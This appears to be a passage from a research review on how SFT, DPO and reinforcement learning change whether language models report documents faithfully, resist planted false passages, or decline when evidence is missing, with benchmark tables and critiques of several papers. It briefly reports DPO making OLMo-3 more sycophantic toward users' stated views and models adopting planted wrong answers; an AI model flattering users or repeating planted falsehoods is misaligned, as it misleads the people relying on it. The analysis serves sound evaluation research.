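The overall FaithGap is the average of the three columns, weighted by the number of pairs. For Tulu-3 8B after DPO, it is

(386 × 52.4 + 248 × 21.0 + 306 × (−3.0)) / 940 = 26.1

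Safety topics contribute 21.5 of the 26.1 points. Without them, the same model's gap would be 7.7 points. DPO still widened the gap on facts and mathematics by 4 to 15 points in all four models.

Even this column is mostly mathematics. Only 52 of the 248 pairs are plain facts with no safety significance, such as those about the Earth and the Sun. These most resemble an ordinary retrieval conflict, but they are a small sample, and the published results give only the share of disagreeing documents that each model reported faithfully. For Tulu-3 8B, that share fell from 94.2% after SFT to 67.3% in the final version (from 49 documents to 35), while for OLMo-3 7B it rose slightly, from 84.6% to 86.5% (from 44 to 45). After DPO, it was 55.8% for Tulu-3 70B and 51.9% for OLMo-3 32B, but the breakdown has no SFT figures for these larger models.

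An instruction to report only what the document states, without judgement, helped the larger models on plain facts. Tulu-3 70B after DPO rose from 55.8% to 84.6%, and OLMo-3 32B from 51.9% to 78.8%. The final Tulu-3 8B did not improve (67.3% without the instruction, 65.4% with it). A firm that tells its assistant to stick to the documents may recover much of the document-following lost in DPO, but it would have to check whether this works on its own model.

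On contested questions, the gap was close to zero at every stage. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that a model overrides a source only when it holds a confident belief. Some of the contested claims make this doubtful. One document calls the Armenian genocide a disputed claim that people exaggerate for political purposes, which most chat models would presumably reject if asked. Models may repeat wording that reports a dispute more readily than a flat falsehood, whatever they believe.

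### The base model

None of these tables includes the base model, so SFT may have created the 6.3-point gap, or the base model may already have had a gap at least as large.

One analysis does include it, for OLMo-3 7B. The researchers sampled 128 summaries of each document from the final model, labelled them as faithful or unfaithful, and measured how strongly the checkpoint at each stage favoured the faithful ones. A summary y with n tokens, written from document x, has the score

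score(x, y) = (1/n) · [log P(y | x) − log P(y)]

The second term subtracts the summary's likelihood without the document, so the score measures how much the document raises that likelihood. The preference rate is the share of pairs in which a faithful summary outscores an unfaithful one of the same document. A rate of 0.5 means no preference.

The rate for OLMo-3 7B stayed above 0.5 at every stage. On safety topics, it dropped clearly at DPO, RLVR only partly reversed the drop, and the final model's rate was lower than the base model's. On facts and mathematics, the topics closest to RAG, the drop was minimal, and the final model preferred faithful summaries more than the base model did.

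The measure has two limits. All the summaries came from the final model, and a base model would write different ones. The comparison also requires at least one faithful and one unfaithful summary of each document, so it excludes documents on which the final model was always or never faithful.

### Tests of what causes the gap

Zahraei and colleagues ran several tests of their explanation, that the preference data label faithful summaries of objectionable sources as the worse response.

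**Removing the safety data.** They repeated the SFT and DPO stages of Tulu 3 on Llama-3.1-8B, once with all the data and once without the examples that a classifier had marked as safety-related. They filled the places of the removed examples with repeats of others, so that the amount of training stayed the same. The removal clearly worked, since the average on a set of safety tests after DPO fell from 80.1 to 48.4. The FaithGaps after DPO were:

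| Topics | All data | Safety data removed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | 40.4 | 32.9 |
| Facts and mathematics | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| Contested questions | −0.9 | 0.2 |
| All | 21.8 | 20.2 |

They call safety supervision a primary driver of unfaithfulness on safety topics, but removing it in their experiment reduced the gap there by less than a fifth, from 40.4 to 32.9 points. The gap grew on facts and mathematics.

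One possible reason is that the classifier was instructed to keep responses that correct facts or disagree with the user without any intention to moderate. The filtered data could therefore still teach a model to correct false statements in conversation, and the model might then do the same in a summary.

The experiment also gives a fairer estimate of how much each stage adds. With all the data, the gap was 9.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 12.1. Without the safety data, the gap was 8.7 points after SFT, and DPO added another 11.5. The researchers conclude that SFT produces 40% to 45% of the final gap, which assumes that the base model had no gap.

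**Scoring pairs with the reward model.** The Tulu 3 release also includes a reward model. For each of the 940 disagreeing claims, the researchers used fixed templates to write one faithful and one unfaithful response in both the summary and the question format, making 1,880 pairs. The reward model preferred the faithful response in 97.4% of pairs on contested questions and 78.6% on safety topics, where the average difference in score was about a quarter as large. On most topics, then, the reward model does not favour overriding sources.

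Plain facts are the exception, as the reward model preferred the faithful response over the one that misreported the document in only 23.1% of the 104 pairs. This fits the drop in Tulu-3 8B's faithful reports of plain facts, and it is the most direct evidence that the preference signal itself can discourage models from reporting a false document as written.

The reward model's scores don't match Tulu-3 8B's behaviour on documents containing stereotypes. The reward model scored the faithful response higher in 72% of pairs in one category and 94% in the other, but Tulu-3 8B's rate of faithful reports on those topics fell from 90.8% after SFT to 50.0% in the final version. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so the scores are only indirect evidence of what the model learned from the DPO data.

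The result also depends on how the researchers built the pairs. When they used real model outputs instead of templates, the reward model slightly favoured the unfaithful responses on safety topics, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers think the real unfaithful responses scored well because they were fluent, well-organised corrections.

They then ran DPO on the SFT version of Tulu-3 8B, using 1,119 pairs in which the chosen response summarized a disagreeing document faithfully and the rejected response summarized it unfaithfully. The resulting model had a FaithGap of 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 for the released DPO model under the same prompt.

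The SFT model they started from had a gap of only 6.3 points under that prompt, so the rebuilt DPO stage did not shrink a gap that was already in the weights. It avoided most of the increase that ordinary DPO causes. Splitting the results by topic makes this clearer. These are the shares of disagreeing documents reported faithfully. The first two figures for facts and mathematics follow from the published totals:

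| Topics | After SFT | After ordinary DPO | After rebuilt DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety topics | 86.0% | 55.2% | 85.0% |
| Facts and mathematics | about 90% | about 82% | 82.7% |
| Contested questions | 90.2% | 91.8% | 92.2% |
| All | 88.4% | 74.1% | 86.7% |

Nearly all the benefit was on safety topics, where the model ended up at about the same level as after SFT. On facts and mathematics, the new pairs worked barely better than the ordinary ones. Some of the benefit may also come from leaving out the usual DPO data. Training on a small, neutral set of pairs would test this. The researchers did not measure whether the rebuilt model lost general ability or safety.

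**Changing one internal direction.** The last test used Google's Gemma-3-27B chat model. The researchers took 82 pairs of documents on safety topics and subtracted the model's internal activations on the agreeing document from those on the disagreeing one. In a middle layer, a single direction accounted for 75.6% of the variation in these differences. Removing the component along that direction from the activations raised the number of faithful summaries from 18 to 28 out of 30 on a hand-picked set of safety documents. Eleven of the 12 unfaithful summaries became faithful, and one faithful summary became unfaithful.

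The test was meant to include only documents that the model had reported unfaithfully, so the 18 that counted as faithful at the start suggest that the keyword scoring was lenient. When the language-model judge scored the summaries instead, the same change repaired 4 of 6 unfaithful ones. Steering, which adds a multiple of the direction to the activations, raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents, but the benefit collapsed at about twice the best strength.

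The tokens associated with the direction include words for attribution, such as "according" and its translations, at one end and "despite", "although" and "unfortunately" at the other. The researchers therefore call it an override direction and do not claim that it represents faithfulness as a value. It resembles the single direction that Minder and colleagues found for choosing between context and memory. Gemma has no public intermediate checkpoints, so the experiment can't show at which training stage the direction began to affect summaries.

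### DPO and the data it learns from

Zahraei and colleagues acknowledge that they have not separated the effect of the DPO algorithm from that of its preference data. The distinction matters for OLMo 3 because, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of its DPO pairs consist of a chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a rejected response from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. In those pairs, nobody judged a faithful summary of an offensive source to be harmful. If these pairs widened the FaithGap, it was because the larger model's responses differ from the smaller one's in some way that carries over to how the trained model handles documents, perhaps by correcting false statements more often.

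That study measured how often OLMo-3 7B agrees with a user's stated view. The rate more than doubled at DPO, and the increase persisted through RLVR. DPO on the heuristic pairs alone raised the rate more than DPO on a part of the data that a GPT model had judged. So the DPO stage made OLMo-3 7B agree with users more often and report disagreeing documents less faithfully. Deference to a person's opinion and fidelity to a document's claim can change in opposite directions in one model, much as the attention-head study of Llama-3.1 suggested for opinions and bare statements.

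In other measurements by stage, the largest change comes earlier. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested whether OLMo 2 7B could recall information supplied in its prompt. The base model failed on 194 of 400 trials, the SFT model on 58, the DPO model on 49 and the final model on 48. The prompts in this test don't contradict what the model learned in pretraining. SFT seems to teach a model to use its prompt, and preference training adds little when there is no such conflict. Reinforcement learning may even reduce recall. In a version of OLMo 3 that went from the base model straight to reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the recall rate fell from 0.590 to 0.510 over 2,400 steps.

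*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tests whether models consider the quality of a source, which they need to do to tell a true update from a planted falsehood. It measures how much more weight OLMo 3 gives to sources with a coherent method than to sources with an incoherent one. The difference was 0.44 after SFT, 0.39 after DPO, and 0.53 and 0.61 after two versions of RLVR. The paper describes this as a steady improvement, but the difference fell after DPO and rose only after RLVR. Sensitivity to fabricated statistics stayed close to zero at every stage, rising only from 0.02 to 0.06.

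The effect of DPO on which documents a model uses also varies with the preference pairs. In the study by Wangsajaya and colleagues, DPO mostly undid the preferences for certain kinds of context that SFT had given the models, but in Llama-3.1-8B it strengthened the preference for contexts that share words with the question. In that model's DPO data, the contexts of the chosen responses overlapped more with the question than those of the rejected responses (0.192 against 0.161 on a scale from 0 to 1), whereas for the 1-billion-parameter Llama the two were nearly equal (0.158 and 0.150). The direction of the imbalance in the data broadly matched that of the preference after DPO in two question-answering sets, but less consistently in a claim-checking set.

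DPO can also raise reliance on documents when its training pairs deliberately reward it. In *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026), DPO on pairs built from knowledge conflicts raised five models' rate of following the context by 36 to 60 points on a test resembling the training data.

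## Preference training aimed at the use of documents

Ordinary preference data changed, as a side effect, how Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 report documents. Researchers can also write rewards or preference pairs specifically to change how a model uses its context. They then know which behaviour they rewarded and can check whether making a model more faithful to its context makes it less resistant to falsehood, or whether making it more resistant makes it less faithful.

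### Rewarding the passage's answer

Zhang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its chat version and Vicuna-7B to prepare for a training method they call Trustworthy Alignment. They consider a model trustworthy if it answers from the passage alone and disregards its stored knowledge. They trained on questions whose passages name a substituted answer, such as Mariah Carey instead of Lesley Gore for "It's My Party", and scored each finished reply by searching its text:

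| What the reply contains | Reward |
|---|---|
| The substituted answer and not the original | +α₀ |
| Neither answer | −α₁ |
| The original answer, with or without the substituted one | −α₀ |

A reply such as "The passage names Mariah Carey, but Lesley Gore recorded the song" gets the full penalty because it contains the original answer, even though it tells the user both what the passage claims and what is true. GPT-4 often replied this way when Zhang and colleagues tested it without further training. With the prompt that asks for Bob's opinion, 89.7% of its replies contained the substituted answer, but it kept adding the answer it had learned.

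Two more penalties keep the model's language intact. One lowers the reward when the reply collapses into a repeated pattern, such as a string of line breaks. The other, summed over the reply, is

−α₂ · log [ P_new(reply) / P_start(reply) ]

and it grows as the model makes a reply much likelier than the starting model did. Zhang and colleagues trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and sampled more varied replies early on so that the model would stumble on rewarded answers.

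They also offer a proof that these penalties do not change which policy is best, provided the model discounts later rewards very little. Their claim is hard to accept for the second penalty. Without discounting, the policy that maximises the total reward gives each reply a probability proportional to P_start(reply) · e^(R/α₂), where R is the rest of the reward. Suppose only two replies are possible, Carey with a reward of +1 and Gore with −1, and the starting model outputs Carey 20% of the time. The best policy then outputs Carey 65% of the time if α₂ is 1 and 93% if α₂ is 0.5. How far the model moves towards the passage therefore depends on the researchers' choice of α₂, and the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

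The table shows the percentage of replies that gave the passage's false answer when the instruction prompt was used. Each cell lists the rate before training, the rate after Trustworthy Alignment and, in brackets, the rate after ordinary supervised tuning. The ConflictQA columns are multiple-choice tests with coherent false passages, which the models did not see in training.

| Model | Natural Questions, altered | ConflictQA, PopQA part | ConflictQA, StrategyQA part |
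|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.2 → 82.9 (92.3) | 71.4 → 81.2 (76.2) | 60.0 → 69.2 (67.4) |
| Vicuna-7B | 48.8 → 91.2 (93.1) | 79.2 → 66.1 (90.7) | 67.0 → 77.1 (71.7) |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 46.0 → 94.9 (92.4) | 74.1 → 66.1 (85.3) | 73.5 → 64.9 (73.7) |

On the altered Natural Questions, the stored answer made up 2.0% or less of the replies that gave either the stored answer or the document's, down from about 40% in the two tuned models and 83% in the base model. Supervised tuning did about as well there, so the result doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

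The gains carried over less reliably to the other two tests. Llama-2-7B improved on both, the chat version got worse on both, and Vicuna improved on one. Zhang and colleagues write that Vicuna improved on both, but their table shows it falling from 79.15% to 66.14% on the PopQA part. The table also gives Vicuna and the chat model the same PopQA figures, to two decimals, so one of the rows may be a copying error.

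Losses on other tests were small except in mathematics. On five general tests of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness, the largest drop for any model was 2.5 points, and the chat model gained about 3 points on two of them. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning lowered all three models' scores, by 0.8 to 4.6 points, while supervised tuning lowered them by 2.9 to 7.6 points. In a small evaluation, 33 people judged replies to 40 questions and found those after reinforcement learning more fluent and closer to the original model's style than those after supervised tuning.

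None of these tests includes a false document that the model should reject. Every conflict test counts the false answer as correct, so a model that lost all resistance to false documents would look successful in the table.

### Preferring the passage's answer with DPO

*Context-DPO* (2024) uses preference pairs for a similar goal. The pairs come from ConFiQA, a question set with both an ordinary and a counterfactual context for each question. The facts are stored as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, and a question can require following a path through several triples.

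One altered context in ConFiQA's style states that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan, where the ordinary version has Spanish. To build a pair, the method takes these steps:

1. Put the counterfactual context and the question together as the prompt.
2. Turn each triple on the counterfactual path into a sentence with a template, join the sentences, and end with the last object on the path. This is the chosen response, and for Cabello it ends in Catalan.
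3. Do the same with the factual path. This is the rejected response, which ends in Spanish and which the paper calls "stubborn".

DPO then compares how much training has raised the probability of each response:

loss = −log σ( β · [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)] ), where gain(y) = log P_new(y | prompt) − log P_start(y | prompt)

At the start of training, both gains are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 0.1, raising the chosen response's log-probability by 10 and lowering the rejected one's by 10 reduces the loss to 0.13.

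The method writes both responses from templates, so they differ mainly in their facts and the model cannot easily tell them apart by style. This is an advantage over ordinary preference data, in which the better response is often also longer or more fluent. The method also supplies the full text of the preferred response, whereas Trustworthy Alignment lets the model find its own wording and checks only which name appears in it. The large gains from DPO on knowledge-conflict pairs, described in the previous section, suggest that training on such pairs can have a strong effect.

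Both methods reward the model for agreeing with documents that were altered to be false, so all of these documents belong in the Tokyo cell of the table of true and false documents. The researchers hope that the model learns to read its context, but the training examples fit equally well with the cruder rule of repeating whatever the context claims.

### Four versions of the same question

Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, argue that the opposite goal, making models harder to mislead, is incomplete. Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly on their own. One ignores its context, while the other rejects wrong hints but accepts right ones when it can't solve the question. Both score 90% on plain questions and on questions with wrong hints. Only questions with right hints separate them, because the first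 model still scores 90% and the second scores higher.

Their benchmark, MIST, therefore has four versions of each of its 1,000 questions. They adapted 800 from existing tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge and had annotators write the other 200. In one question, Plan A costs $16 a month and Plan B costs $13 a month plus a $30 signup fee, and the user wants to know how much Plan B saves over 15 months, which is $15.

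| Version | Added context |
|---|---|
| Clean | None |
| Misleading | A sentence from a reference source puts the saving at $45 |
| Correct | The same kind of sentence puts it at $15 |
| Irrelevant | A page describes how subscriptions work, without working out a saving |

The wrong figure comes from forgetting the signup fee. The annotators matched the misleading and correct contexts in style, kind of source and apparent confidence. The model therefore can't tell from the hint alone whether it is right, and has to check it against its own solution.

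Their main measure, SC2W (signal-induced correct-to-wrong), is close to the susceptibility rate that Han and colleagues used. It is the share of a model's correct answers on the clean questions that become wrong when the context is misleading, whether or not the model gives the answer the context suggests. Across 23 models, misleading context lowered accuracy by 17.1 points on average. Hints labelled as retrieved documents were among the most damaging. They made 52.0% of Qwen3-4B's correct answers wrong, compared with 14.3% for hints presented as the user's own belief.

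### Preference pairs for all four versions

The training method, SCOPE, builds its preference pairs from the model's own mistakes. Sun and colleagues run a released chat model on a separate pool of 5,000 questions and look for cases where a misleading context produces a wrong answer. That answer becomes the rejected response, and the chosen response is the model's correct answer to the clean version, if it has one. Otherwise, they give the model a private note to elicit a correct answer, then leave the note out of the training prompt.

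They attach the same pair of responses to all four versions of the question and minimise a weighted sum of DPO losses:

L = λ_m · L(misleading) + λ_c · L(clean) + λ_p · [ ρ · L(correct) + (1 − ρ) · L(irrelevant) ]

With λ_m = λ_c = 0.25, λ_p = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, each version receives a quarter of the weight. The wrong response to the misleading version is therefore also rejected when the context is right. The correct version would penalise a model that learned to contradict every hint, and the misleading version would penalise one that learned to follow every hint.

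The loss only partly penalises a model for discounting all context, although Sun and colleagues write that it does so. A model that ignored its context and solved the question itself would prefer the chosen response in all four versions, since that response is usually its own answer to the clean version. In the training set for Qwen3-4B, 1,311 of the 1,393 chosen responses came from clean versions. The results are therefore needed to tell whether the trained model still uses good hints.

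The researchers compared SCOPE with a warning in the prompt that the context may be unreliable, with supervised tuning on the same prompts and chosen responses, and with DPO on the misleading versions only. The first row for each model shows results for the released chat model, and the figures are percentages. A lower SC2W is better.

| Model and method | Clean | Misleading | Correct | Irrelevant | SC2W |
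|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| + warning | 92.8 | 80.2 | 96.5 | 94.0 | 18.3 |
| + supervised tuning | 93.4 | 81.0 | 96.7 | 92.8 | 17.4 |
| + misleading-only DPO | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| + SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| + warning | 69.0 | 62.0 | 77.2 | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| + supervised tuning | 67.5 | 61.7 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
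| + misleading-only DPO | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| + SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

SCOPE made both models harder to mislead without lowering accuracy on any of the other three versions. SC2W fell by roughly half for Qwen3-4B and by about a third for Llama-3.2-3B, although the paper's conclusion gives roughly half for both families.

A one-sentence warning produced most of the same reduction without any training. SCOPE's SC2W was lower than the warning's by 2.0 points in Qwen3-4B and 1.0 in Llama-3.2-3B, and each method has only one training run. SCOPE's advantage is clearer on the clean and correct versions, where the warning lowered scores by up to 1.7 points and SCOPE did not lower them.

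Misleading-only DPO raised Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on the misleading versions by 8.9 points but lowered it on the correct versions by 22.1. The model seems to have learned to avoid the answer given in the context. Sun and colleagues describe this as distrust of all context, but distrust alone would leave the model near its clean score of 70.9%. With a right hint it scored 56.4%, so it answered wrongly on at least a fifth of the questions that it could solve alone. Goyal and colleagues suspected something similar when false training passages made their model worse on ordinary ones.

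The same training did not have this effect on Qwen3-4B, whose accuracy with a right hint fell by only 2.7 points. The researchers also left out parts of SCOPE's data when training this model. Without the pairs for the correct version, accuracy on that version fell from 98.1% to 96.6%. Using unmatched pairs caused the largest loss, lowering accuracy on the misleading versions from 80.7% to 72.7%.

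The benefit partly carried over to three outside tests of 300 questions each. Both models did better on mathematics problems with distracting or altered wording. But SCOPE, which trains models against misleading hints, barely changed how often they agreed with a user's mistaken belief. The rate stayed at 18.0% in Qwen3-4B and fell from 14.3% to 14.0% in Llama-3.2-3B.

### Answering with the evidence and declining without it

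A model that answers only from documents must also detect when they lack the answer. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, test this with PFaithBench, a benchmark of 3,344 sets, each with one question and two contexts. One set pairs a question about the year compulsory schooling began in Massachusetts with a passage that gives the date, 1852, and an otherwise identical passage that omits the state and the date. The prompt tells the model to answer only from the context or reply "I don't know".

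Zhang, Peng and colleagues call answering without evidence over-answering, and refusing despite evidence over-abstention. Their strictest measure is the share of questions that a model answers correctly when given the sufficient context and declines to answer when given the insufficient one. Of 39 released models, 35 over-answered substantially more often than they over-abstained. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may contribute, since it usually scores "I don't know" as a wrong answer, but they did not test this.

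For training, they used about 4,000 questions with true passages and the following rewards:

| Context | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces each according to how far its reward lies from the group's average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

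Suppose four replies to an answerable question are right, wrong, wrong and "I don't know". Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the right answer gets an advantage of 1.41, the refusal gets −1.41 and the wrong answers get 0. In a second, symmetric version of the reward, a wrong answer also gets −1 when the context is sufficient. The right answer then gets an advantage of 1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each.

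The researchers varied the share of training examples with a sufficient context. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B's chat version with the first set of rewards, averaged over the benchmark's four parts:

| Share with sufficient context | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Right on both contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
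| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A short calculation shows why the proportions matter so much. Let s be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that the context is sufficient, and p the probability that its answer would then be right. The expected rewards are

answering: s · p − (1 − s)
declining: (1 − s) − s

so answering pays when s is greater than 2 / (3 + p). For p = 0.8, that threshold is 0.53. A model that cannot tell the two kinds of context apart can only use the share in the training data as its s. It should always decline when the share is 50% and always answer when it is 75%. The better it reads the context, the less the share matters.

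With the symmetric reward, the threshold is 1 / (1 + p), or 0.56, which gives an unsure model more reason to decline. That fits one large difference in the results. When 25% of the contexts were sufficient, Llama-3.1-8B answered both versions correctly for 67.0% of the ordinary ConFiQA questions after training with the first reward, but for 1.4% after training with the symmetric one.

Each training question also needs both a sufficient and an insufficient context. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on sufficient contexts from multi-hop questions, which need several facts, and insufficient contexts from single-hop ones. The model then answered 63.4% of the multi-hop questions when the context was insufficient, and declined 61.7% of the single-hop questions when it was sufficient. With the sources reversed, it declined 95.6% of the answerable multi-hop questions. It had learned which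 kind of question to answer instead of checking for evidence. Training on both contexts for the same question lowered the rate of answering without sufficient context to 18.1% and 13.7% on the two sets. SCOPE's unmatched pairs teach the same lesson.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues report that general abilities did not decline. Most of their tests support this, but paired training lowered Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, from 34.9 to 31.0.

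PFaithBench treats a false passage as sufficient evidence, so it counts "Catalan" as the right answer to the question about Cabello. Paired training taught models to answer strictly from true documents, but it also made some of them follow false ones more often, even though the training data contained no false passages. The share of false passages that Llama-3.1-8B answered from as written rose from 29.6% to 47.0%. For Llama-3.2-3B it rose from 18.2% to 46.4%, and for the two Qwen3 models it rose by 1.5 and 3.8 points. Following a false passage is what the user asked for when the instruction is to use only the context, but the benchmark doesn't test cases where the user wants the truth.

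### Whether faithfulness costs resistance

According to the trade-off claim, training a model to follow documents more faithfully also makes it easier to mislead, and training it to be harder to mislead also makes it worse at using good documents. The claim depends on four premises, which the results above support to different degrees.

Trustworthy Alignment penalises a reply that gives the true answer when the passage gives a false one, while SCOPE prefers such a reply. These preferences conflict only if they apply to the same request. When the user tells the model to answer from the passage, the false answer is the correct reply. Minder and colleagues trained models that usually obeyed an instruction either to use the context or to ignore it, so one model can learn both behaviours. The training in Trustworthy Alignment and PFaithBench used only instructions to rely on the context, and neither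 study tested what the trained model does when the user simply asks about the world.

Another condition is that training rewards only one side. This was true of Trustworthy Alignment, Context-DPO, misleading-only DPO, and the PFaithBench runs with 0% or 100% sufficient contexts. Such training can push a model to an extreme, as the PFaithBench runs and the effect of misleading-only DPO on Llama-3.2-3B show. However, researchers choose whether to train this way, and matched pairs remove most of the damage.

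A third premise is that models have a single tendency to follow documents, whether true or false. Suppose a model follows any document that contradicts it at rate f. Then U, the rate at which it follows such documents when they are true, is f, and R, the rate at which it keeps a right answer when they are false, is 1 − f. U and R would always add up to 100%, so training could raise one only by lowering the other.

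MIST allows a rough check. R is 100% minus SC2W. The published accuracies also give a minimum for U, the share of questions missed on the clean version that the model gets right with a correct hint:

U ≥ (accuracy on correct versions − accuracy on clean versions) / (100% − accuracy on clean versions)

| Method | Qwen3-4B: U at least | Qwen3-4B: R | Llama-3.2-3B: U at least | Llama-3.2-3B: R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
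| Before training | 65% | 65.0% | 30% | 68.5% |
| Warning | 51% | 81.7% | 26% | 78.4% |
| Supervised tuning | 50% | 82.6% | 18% | 79.6% |
| Misleading-only DPO | 45% | 80.9% | 0% | 76.7% |
| SCOPE | 62% | 83.7% | 29% | 79.4% |

In Qwen3-4B, the warning, supervised tuning and misleading-only DPO each gained 16 to 18 points of R and lost 14 to 21 points of U, roughly trading one for the other. SCOPE gained 19 points of R and lost about 3 of U, a loss within the noise because Qwen3-4B missed only about 50 clean questions. The pattern in Llama-3.2-3B is similar but weaker. The premise therefore holds for simple remedies but is not a limit on what training can achieve. SCOPE did not raise U, so the evidence supports a gain in one ability with little loss in the other, not a gain in both.

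PFaithBench provides the clearest case of two abilities improving together, although the abilities are answering and declining rather than faithfulness and resistance. After Llama-3.1-8B was trained with 75% sufficient contexts, its over-answering rate fell from 48.7% to 37.4% and its over-abstention rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. Lowering the share of sufficient contexts to 50% reduced one error but increased the other.

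The remaining premise is that the model has no evidence about which documents are right. It had some in both benchmarks where training moved models off the line. A model can recalculate the subscription cost and see that 45 is wrong, and it can look for a date in the passage about Massachusetts. Retrieval often provides no such evidence. Suppose that a model is equally sure that Moscow is Russia's capital and that Andy Jassy runs AWS, and that two equally well-written passages say that the capital is Tokyo and that Matt Garman runs AWS. If the prompts have no other differences that the model can use, it must follow both passages at the same rate, whatever its training rewarded. U and R then add up to exactly 100% on such cases.

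To do better, the model would need another clue, such as the passage's date or the knowledge that companies replace their chief executives more often than countries move their capitals. MIST excludes questions whose answers change over time and matches the sources of right and wrong hints, which makes the comparison clean but removes most of these clues. The rewards in Trustworthy Alignment and the preference pairs in Context-DPO always favour the altered passage's answer over the true one, so a model can't learn the difference from them either.

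## Tests of released chat models without a public base version

Developers do not publish base versions of the strongest chat models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus. Researchers can test how these models treat documents, but they cannot trace the behaviour to SFT, preference training or any other stage. The studies in this section also include open models that have base versions, but they tested only the chat versions. These studies can still measure U, the rate at which a model follows true documents, and R, the rate at which it keeps a correct answer when given false ones, in models that people use. They also show whether a user can change the result by telling the model which source to trust.

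### Right and wrong documents in one test

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, measured both rates in six chat models of the time. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a source text containing the answer. They then altered the answer in the text, multiplying numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, moving years by up to a century, and replacing names with similar or comical ones. Each model answered once without the text and once with it. The table covers the cases in which exactly one of the two sources was right:

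| Model | Follows the text when only the text is right (U) | Keeps its own answer when only that is right (R) | Adopts the text's wrong answer | U + R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 58.5% | 31.3% | 148.6 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 43.6% | 40.1% | 131.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0% | 38.8% | 49.0% | 124.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 32.7% | 60.8% | 123.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 23.7% | 62.6% | 107.8 |
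| Llama 3 | 79.3% | 20.8% | 52.9% | 100.1 |

A model that could not tell right texts from wrong would score at most 100 in the last column. Llama 3 is at that limit, and Claude Opus is almost 50 points above it. Claude Opus and GPT-4o followed correct texts equally often, but Claude Opus kept its own right answer far more often when the text was wrong. Across these models, more resistance to false documents did not come with less use of true ones.

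The paper's reported accuracy, 74.3% for Claude Opus and 61.5% for GPT-4o, is the plain average of U and R, so it applies to a collection in which the document is right in half of all conflicts. If the document were right in 90% of them, the two models would score about 87% and 85%, and the choice between them would matter much less.

How often the models followed the text varied with the size of the text's error and with the models' confidence in their own answers. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a text, where the reference answer is 30 mg. It answered 45 mg when a text gave that dose, but went back to 20 mg when the text gave 3 mg or 300 mg. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the probability a model assigned to its own answer, it followed the text 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

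Neither clue is reliable in the cases that matter most. A dose that is wrong by half is more believable than one that is wrong tenfold, but could still harm a patient. A true update that differs greatly from what the model learned would also look like a mistake.

When four related documents were added to the prompt, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer less often (from 58.2% to 38.3% in this run) and used the right answer only slightly less often (from 90.3% to 86.8%). Claude Opus had a smaller drop in wrong answers adopted, from 28.7% to 23.7% of cases, and a larger drop in right answers used, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

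### False news stories and newer models

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) ran a similar test on more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and o4-mini. Their 3,629 questions are about dated news events. For each question, Google's Gemini-3-Flash wrote three passages of similar length in the style of a news report. One supports the right answer, one supports a planted wrong answer, and one leaves the question open. About half of the events happened between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' knowledge cutoffs, and the rest happened between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs.

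The baseline prompt let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge, and told it to settle conflicts with the answer it believed correct. On older events, GPT-5.1 answered 92.3% of questions correctly when the passage was true. When the passage was false, it gave the planted answer to 42.7% of questions about older events and 92.0% of questions about newer ones. The higher rate on newer events is sensible, because a model that knows nothing about an event has no better source than the passage.

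Lai and Huang also asked every question without a passage, and GPT-5.1 answered 1,422 of 1,825 older questions correctly. The published figures do not show how often it gave the planted answer to those 1,422 questions under the baseline prompt, but a minimum can be calculated. It gave the planted answer to about 779 of all 1,825 questions. On the 403 it could not answer alone, the rate at which it gave the planted answer rose by 13.9 points under a second prompt, so its baseline rate was at most 86.1%, or 347 questions. GPT-5.1 therefore gave the planted answer to at least 432 of the 1,422 questions it had answered correctly without a passage, or about 30%. The same calculation gives at least 19% for o4-mini.

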